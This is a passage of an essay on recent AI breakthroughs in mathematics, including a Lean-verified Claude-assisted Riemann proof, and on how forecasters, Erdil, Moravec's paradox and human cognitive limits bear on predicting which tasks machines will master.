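
Mathematics went the other way. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-grade problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

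Scores also rose steeply on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The model could use tools, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the jump on hard academic questions was not confined to mathematics.

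Unlike benchmark problems, open problems have no known answers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI, and thirteen were solved in 2026, all with AI. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the same problem, called the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede, 2026).

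### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic described a first attempt. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude began by trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions and 31 million tokens of output, it found a new lower bound, a real result but far from a proof. In October, OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected that to take new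 concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes a proof that uses hidden connections between existing concepts.

The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, working with Claude. The best source on how they divided the work is Alpöge's own note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

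Mathematicians had long ago proved a related statement, about curves over finite number systems, by a method due to Sergei Stepanov. The method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, meaning zeros that count many times over. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Roughly, he credits Claude with proposing to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links.

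Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds.

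1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The reasoning is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted every step, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

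Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors in the 175,187 files. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version passed too.

Lean can check a proof without anyone needing to understand it, but it checks only the version written in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it had no written version.

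It is harder to tell how much the result depended on Alpöge. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Nobody has rerun the work without him, so the proof is excellent evidence of what Claude can do with a strong number theorist but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

### What forecasters had expected

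Almost nobody expected the proof in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus gave a date in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, though some of these were probably out of date. When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

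In March, Tao had said that people prize problems like this one because a solution seems to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That description has held up quite well. After a first look at the proof, Tao (2026) found in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. But a need for new connections delays a proof only if machines are bad at finding them.

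Mayland forecast a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the median forecast among the experts and among the other superforecasters. When asked how his forecast might be wrong, he cited Moravec's paradox and said that a problem that looked extremely hard to him might be fairly easy for a machine.

He also gave only 2% for 2027, and that forecast may well score as correct. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A Metaculus question with a median forecast of December 2035 requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's proof meets neither condition. Such wording can make a forecast look better or worse than the reasoning behind it.

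Opinion then swung the other way. P versus NP is perhaps the central question in computer science, and Mowshowitz quotes a report that a betting market's odds of someone settling it before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He calls this an overreaction, although he thinks the odds for some later years are too low. The Riemann proof is some evidence about whether P versus NP will be settled, since both are mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about how models will do at other work. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

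### How long machines take to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has estimated, in separate reports, how long machines took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top in several tasks, but some of the estimates have limits. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* notes that its sources disagree. Its end point is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley and took the title because Tinsley withdrew with cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), on a fast strategy video game, stops at high professional level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares trained and untrained people at sorting photographs into categories. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, on spotting an eye disease in images, covers only the last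 stretch before expert level. The chess estimate comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to roughly the best player | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
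| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

How fast progress appears depends heavily on the starting date. Language models went from struggling with primary-school mathematics, as GPT-2 did when it came out in 2019, to the Riemann hypothesis in seven years. Counting from 1956, when the Logic Theorist was proving theorems, gives seventy years. Image programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then three years to cross the rest of the range of human skill.

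Chess took the longest to cross, even though software could always check the moves and the result automatically. Easy checking suits machine training, and proofs and sums have it too, but it can't by itself explain the quick crossings. For most of the decades that chess took, programmers had to write the skill in by hand, on slow computers. Go also suggests that the method matters. In 2013 a leading program still needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional, and once DeepMind had programs that learned to judge positions, the gap to the world champion closed within about four years. A long crossing time can therefore consist of decades with the wrong method followed by a few years with the right one, and the end would have been hard to foresee during the slow period.

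Mathematics also differs from driving in the consequences of failure. Claude could try 650 ideas in August and waste only computing time on the bad ones, because a proof has to work only once. A car has to get through every junction, so a machine that succeeds at one attempt in a thousand may be useless for driving but very valuable for proofs, provided something can pick out the success. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference in the speed of progress comes from this and how much from method, money or regulation.

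### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that if a change of method can end decades of slow progress, what AI can do today is a poor guide to what it will do in ten years, and cites failed forecasts as evidence.

In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon produced systems that did tasks nobody had written rules for. Later in the decade, it became fashionable to describe AI systems as "prediction machines", after a book of that name, because the best ones at the time made predictions from labelled examples. That description became too narrow when systems began to write and draw. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do.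 The table doesn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

Ng's article also gave the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. It was a good rule for 2016. But anyone who took it as the limit of what AI could do would have concluded that nearly every thinking task was out of reach.

Erdil's most recent example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that language models could affect (roughly 20%) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%) and by the likely savings. Erdil accepts this estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, but objects that AI in ten years will do things that current systems can't do at all. That may be right, but the ten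 years end in 2034, so the estimate can't yet count as a failed forecast.

For tasks that machines can't yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation and data is enough. He argues that developers already have both for most tasks and lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that finding one would take between the computation people have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. That range spans about fifteen factors of ten. He expects the computation used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them, so if each is equally likely to be the one that suffices, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he thinks is too low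 because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the factors of ten are equally likely, and the only support for it is that we know of no better one. Erdil's criticism is stronger than the alternative he proposes. He also concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that machines can already do at some minimal level. Mathematics was one of those tasks in 2025, and even a bold extrapolation would have been more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts.

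### Forecasts that people remember

These cases don't show how often such forecasts were right. People retell Simon's forecast of ten years and Hut's of a hundred, rather than forecasts that were roughly right, because these two were so wrong. Erdil chose examples that support his argument. The table of crossing times is also selective, because it includes only tasks where the crossing has already happened and leaves out any on which machines have been stuck since 1960.

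A better test fixes the questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict the answers to a long list of questions, and by 2025 it could score 38 of them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. They also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. They weren't simply pessimistic about technology, because they expected too much from green technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

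Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that just continued the existing trend. This is weaker evidence against Erdil's view than it appears, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, such as the spread of renewable energy, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a formula is of little use for forecasting progress on a task where AI systems still score zero.

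The Millennium problems also make a fair test, because the Clay Institute chose them in 2000, long before anyone could have picked problems to suit AI. Six were open at the start of 2026, and AI systems had helped to settle two of them by the end of November.

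## Why people are slow or poor at a task, and how much better a machine could be

A forecast based only on how hard a task is for people leaves out why they find it hard. People are bad at both long multiplication and predicting share prices, but only multiplication is easy for computers. To judge how much better a machine could be at a particular task, we need to know what limits the best people, whether a machine has the same limit, and roughly how far the best possible performance is above theirs. Even a machine without the human limit can be only slightly better than the best people if they are already close to the best possible performance.

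### Ten bits a second

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

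2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Meister also explained the figure to The Transmitter. The typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and it takes about ten yes-or-no questions to identify which one.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause, because people take in information at a similar rate when they only look and remember. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Tommy Cherry needed about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 digits after studying them for five minutes, which is 4.9 bits a second.

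The eyes collect far more than this. One cone, a light-sensitive cell, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. Other estimates differ a good deal but still show a very large gap. *The restless brain* gives 10¹⁰ bits a second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it, and 100 or fewer in conscious awareness.

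The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's table gives rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, also dispute the idea of a fixed rate. In their tracking tasks, people processed surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder. But even if the human rate were three or four times higher, the ratio of 100 million would only fall to at least 25 million.

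The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, which would raise the rate vastly. He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the relevant ones here because people do thinking tasks deliberately. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies on fixed tasks, so thoughts inside the head might still run faster, though nobody has measured whether they do.

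Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how good the thinking is. Choosing one of 35 legal chess moves conveys about five bits, whether the player is a grandmaster or a beginner.

### Memory, practice and talk

People can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once, usually three to seven. They are also poor at identifying things with nothing to compare them to. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports an average capacity of about 2.5 bits in experiments that test this, enough to tell roughly six alternatives apart.

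People's small working memory matters a great deal in mental arithmetic. The two eight-digit numbers in one of Aaryan Shukla's record multiplications contain about 53 bits. At 10 bits a second he could absorb them in about five seconds, but he needed fifteen, because the ordinary method also produces 64 single-digit products to combine. Paper removes most of the memory problem but not the slowness, so a fair comparison of memory is between the machine and a person with a notebook.

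Planning is harder to put on paper. Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a powerful advantage. A computer can follow many lines at once.

A third limit is how much anyone can learn in a lifetime. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, says a person gets well under a million hours of experience. Zheng and Meister calculate that somebody who absorbed about 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. (Buckner's count of a baby's thousands of views of a toy measures what reaches the eyes, which is a much larger quantity.) GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to somebody talking without a break for over 5,000 years.

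Practice makes people better at a task and also changes how they do it. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. The room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, but he could explain this only afterwards. A novice would have had to reason it out, and would probably have done it badly. So people may be slow at a task because they have had too little practice at it.

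Machines sometimes have to learn from little data too. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, where data is scarce for everyone, and software that has to adapt to a new user after a few examples. People are good at learning from little data because they have always had to do it. He says that anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived.

The last limit on Griffiths's list is communication. People have to teach, write and publish to share what they know, whereas developers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another.

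### Faster, more numerous or better

Sotala summarises three ways a machine might surpass people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The machine might think faster, consist of many smaller minds that together outperform anything that exists, or be at least as fast as a person and think much better.

Greater speed gets more thinking into the same time, but it doesn't make the rest of the world go faster. Suppose a drug project takes ten months, of which the researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the four months to about three hours, yet the project still takes six months. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

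1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here that is about 1.7, and no value of *s* can raise it above 1/(1 − p). *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* considers the possibility that in the year 2900 a planet-sized AI will still have to feel its way forward one laboratory trial at a time. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells, so speed is worth much more to them.

Many copies of an AI system working together overcome the limits of one lifetime and of slow communication, because each can have different experiences and pass on the results. They can also think about many things at once, which a single person can't. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. With enough laboratories, copies could also run experiments side by side, which speed alone doesn't allow.

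But a thousand copies may all lack the same idea. In November 2026 the company Brilliant set AI agents to work in public on P versus NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that after about twenty hours 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas, or intermediate results, that passed a check in Lean. Maier saw no sign in those numbers that the problem was closer to an answer. Twenty hours is a very short trial for a question that people have worked on since 1971, but the lemmas may all be correct and still not help to answer it.

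Better thinking can supply an idea that a longer search would miss. One example is the problem of how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five by finding a network of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with only four colours. OpenAI raised it to six in 2026 by proving that if five colours were enough, a better-behaved kind of colouring would have to exist, and then proving that none does. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, wrongly assumed that a clever search had found a bigger network.

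A finished proof doesn't show how many bad ideas came before it. If software can reject the failures, a machine that generates mediocre ideas very quickly may produce the same proof as one that generates good ideas, and someone who sees only the proof can't tell which kind of machine produced it.

### How much room is left

Chess ratings measure the distance between two players. In the Elo system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half, and the weaker player's expected score per game is

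expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference between their ratings. A gap of 100 points leaves the weaker player 0.36 points a game.

The chess program Stockfish is rated perhaps 700 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best human player ever. The comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another. Under the Elo formula, a 700-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 0.0175 points per game. Over a hundred games Carlsen could expect about 1.75 points, equivalent to three or four draws and no wins.

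So a machine could play much better than the best human player. But the formula compares only the two players, and nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* adds that the gap between people and machines is much smaller in chess than in arithmetic. It suggests that people are fairly good at the complex patterns in chess but badly suited to exploring thousands of lines of play.

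Noughts and crosses leaves no room for a machine to improve on a person who plays well. A game lasts at most nine moves, and an adult who has learnt it properly never loses, so even the most powerful computer could do no better than draw against them.

Griffiths reports that solving a Rubik's cube never takes more than 20 moves, while the fastest people use methods that take around 50. Listing the shortest solutions requires a gigantic lookup table, whereas people's methods fit in a short booklet because they work through subgoals, such as completing one side first. Griffiths thinks people need subgoals because they have so little computation available, while a machine with enough computation can plan the whole solution.

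Some problems are hard for people but leave a machine almost no room to improve on their solutions. Suppose an engineer wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible link. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the best fixed method took time proportional to the size of the network multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network anyone could build. In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method without the extra factor, and they credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas. Any method has to look at every link at least once, so no later method can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. Researchers had wanted this result for decades, but it saves almost no time in practice.

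### Chaos and missing information

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow rapidly. Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. A forecaster who measures twice as precisely gains two more days of useful forecast. Twenty more days would take ten doublings, or measurements about a thousand times as precise. A better mind could use the measurements more skilfully, but it would still need to double their precision for each further two days of forecast.

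Missing information also limits how well a task can be done. Nobody can call more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly in the long run without some information about the toss. A doctor choosing between two diseases with identical symptoms faces a similar limit. Unlike the limit on noughts and crosses, this one rises when the doctor orders a test that tells the diseases apart.

Sotala accepts that such limits on prediction are real, but points out that this doesn't show that people are close to them. The evidence on human experts is mixed. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and parole officers perform poorly. Shanteau attributes the difference largely to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right,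 whereas a parole board never learns what a prisoner it refused to release would have done.

Poor human performance can therefore have at least two causes, which are hard to tell apart from the performance alone. Parole officers may predict reoffending badly because their feedback is bad, in which case better records might help a machine a great deal. But it may also be that nobody could know from the file who will reoffend, and then the machine will do badly too.

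### When a problem takes too long to compute

Some problems contain all the information needed to answer them but may take too long to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group.

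The general form of this problem is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others, such as colouring a map with three colours so that neighbours always differ. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked by a fast method can also be solved by one.

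"NP-complete" describes a problem's worst case, though people often take it to mean that every instance is hard. It is easy to see, for example, that three colours aren't enough for a map in which four countries all border one another, and that two are enough if the countries lie in a row. A firm planning deliveries also doesn't need the shortest possible route, only a good one. But approximation can be hard in the worst case too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

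P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would make this limit real for people and machines alike. Aaronson puts his confidence at 96%. Experts disagree about when a proof will come. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that it is not far off, while Computational Complexity advises against expecting AI to settle the question soon. Basu and Sabin also note that even a proof that P equals NP might not yield a method fast enough to use.

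Something similar happened in October with a bolder conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. It too was a claim about the worst case, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, and OpenAI refuted it as well.

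Yet the practical limit stayed the same. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula.

Experts have also overestimated how much a task could be sped up. The textbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it could come down to 2. In November OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, tables with 10,000 rows therefore take about a billion steps instead of the hundred million those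 experts expected.

### Two mistaken inferences

Machines are much better than people at multiplication, but human weakness at a task doesn't always mean that a machine has room to do better. After showing how slow people are, Zheng and Meister say in passing that it is clear that "machines will excel at any task currently performed by humans", because computing power doubles every two years. More computing power would help with many tasks, but it can't tell two diseases apart without the test that distinguishes them.

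The opposite mistake is to assume that machines can't do much better than people at tasks people do well. Carlsen is extraordinarily good at chess, but a free program would beat him almost every time. In the cable problem, people had come very close to the best possible method. We couldn't tell from people's skill how much improvement was possible in either case. We found out in chess when a stronger player came along, and in the cable problem through an argument about what any method has to do.

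Most thinking tasks have neither. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* says there is no evidence that people already run research programmes about as well as anyone could. That is a good reply to anyone who claims they do, but it doesn't tell us how much better a machine could run one.

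## Whether tasks hard for people are hard for machines

When a machine does one task well, people want to know what it will be able to do next. The easiest evidence to collect is how hard each remaining task is for people, since anyone can time a few volunteers. Most people assume that tasks that are hard for people will also be hard for machines, but many AI researchers assume the opposite, that people's hard tasks are easy for machines and their easy tasks are hard.

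### Moravec's paradox

The researchers' assumption goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. For example, a chess-playing robot's program can choose moves that beat a grandmaster, but its engineers still have to get an arm to pick up the right piece without knocking over the others.

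Moravec explained this by evolution. He thought that the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving hold a billion years of experience of how to survive. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people have had little time to get good at it. On this view, reasoning is, in Moravec's words, "not all that intrinsically difficult", but it feels harder than walking because people are bad at it and extremely good at walking.

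*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) still makes much the same claim and explains it in much the same way. Many people now use a broader version, in which anything hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. Moravec compared only two groups of tasks, so the broader version, which covers all tasks, needs much more evidence.

### Erdil's variance rule

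In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) expects a skill to be hard to copy only if it is old and if doing it better gave a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Age alone can't be the explanation, according to Erdil, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communicating better gave little advantage, because an animal that communicates well gains little while its companions communicate badly. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new to meet the first condition.

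Erdil also disagrees with Moravec about what evolution passed on. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less, so genes can't hold a billion years of detailed experience. They can specify the brain's layout, how it learns and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. If that is right, developers who want to match human sight and movement need a better way for machines to learn them, rather than a copy of knowledge inherited from evolution.

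Erdil then derives a rule that doesn't require knowing a skill's evolutionary history. Strong natural selection on a trait leaves people much alike in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks people call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. He suggests comparing the median person with the best people after the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the earlier he expects AI to automate the task. He treats this gap as one signal among several, including how much training data there is.

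The rule has counterexamples. Adults who have learnt noughts and crosses all play it equally well, yet the game is trivial for computers. A narrow gap between people can therefore mean that a task leaves little room for skill, rather than that evolution has long selected for it. In football, few players come near the best even after the same years of training, so the rule suggests that it should be automated early. But football depends on sight and balance, which are old skills that Erdil expects to resist automation. So far, the evolutionary history of these skills has been a better guide to how hard football is to automate than the gap between players.

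### Erdil's predictions two years later

In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate jobs that need dexterity later than the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, parts of senior management, and art such as novels, music and digital images.

He was right about mathematics. Within two years, AI systems had nearly cleared the hardest level of FrontierMath and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

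Software also fits his prediction. The Riemann proof was itself an enormous piece of code, though software engineers do more than write code. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, supports the prediction too. It tests agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The agents could either click through the programs as a person would or write code to get the same result. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file edits and similar methods. The agents failed most of the tasks, but seldom because they couldn't code.

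AI systems write stories, compose music and make images, but Erdil's prediction about art is hard to score because he didn't say how good the results had to be or how much of the work AI had to take over. He was more cautious about management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive but not to replace them, partly for social and legal reasons unrelated to its ability.

Manual work has remained hard for machines, as he expected. *RoboWits* (2026) tested three robot-control programs on awkward handling tasks. All three failed every time at rolling up a box, standing pages upright and collecting screws, though one succeeded in 86% of its attempts at a task with dominoes. These results are far worse than those in mathematics, but the benchmark tests creative problem solving, so robots might do better at ordinary housework.

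Driving fits this pattern less well. It relies heavily on perception, yet Waymo was offering the public driverless rides in 2020, long before any AI system proved a famous conjecture. A driving program only has to steer, accelerate and brake, which is much simpler than controlling a hand. Perception and dexterity may therefore have quite different prospects, although Moravec and Erdil group them together.

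### Narayanan's missing tasks

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested the paradox. Testing it would mean sampling tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the two against each other. People instead rely on examples they think of, and only some kinds of task come to mind.

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, are so dull that programmers solve thousands of them without comment. Researchers make so little progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as reading an undeciphered ancient script, that few discuss them. Football is an attractive research problem because it is easy for people but hard for machines, while web search is a valuable product because machines can easily do what is hard for people.

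Some invented numbers show how much this can distort the picture. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in the world:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 400, such as judging brightness | 100, such as football |
| **Hard for people** | 100, such as searching the web | 400, such as undeciphered scripts |

A correlation runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. With counts this even, the correlation equals the share of tasks on which the two difficulties match minus the share on which they differ, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So in this world, tasks hard for people tend to be hard for machines.

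Now suppose that researchers talk about all 200 tasks on which the difficulties differ, but only 20 from each of the two dull cells. The correlation among the tasks they talk about is

(40 − 200) / 240 = −0.67.

If researchers leave out all the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and all those that are hard for both, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is −1. Moravec's paradox then seems to be a general law, although the tasks themselves have not changed.

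This is a good reason to distrust the broad version of the paradox, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is positive. Nobody knows the real counts, and nobody could make a complete list of tasks, since adding two numbers could count as one task or a million. Any test of the kind Narayanan wants will therefore depend on which tasks someone chooses to list. Moravec's narrower claim also partly holds, because the missing tasks don't explain why walking and football are in one corner of the table and arithmetic is in the other.

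Narayanan rejects the evolutionary explanation too. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs worked where the rules were complete but failed elsewhere, because most reasoning needs common sense, which was also hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that human reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, so reasoning may not be a separate, easy skill. AI may be limited by something else, such as the lack of a verifier.

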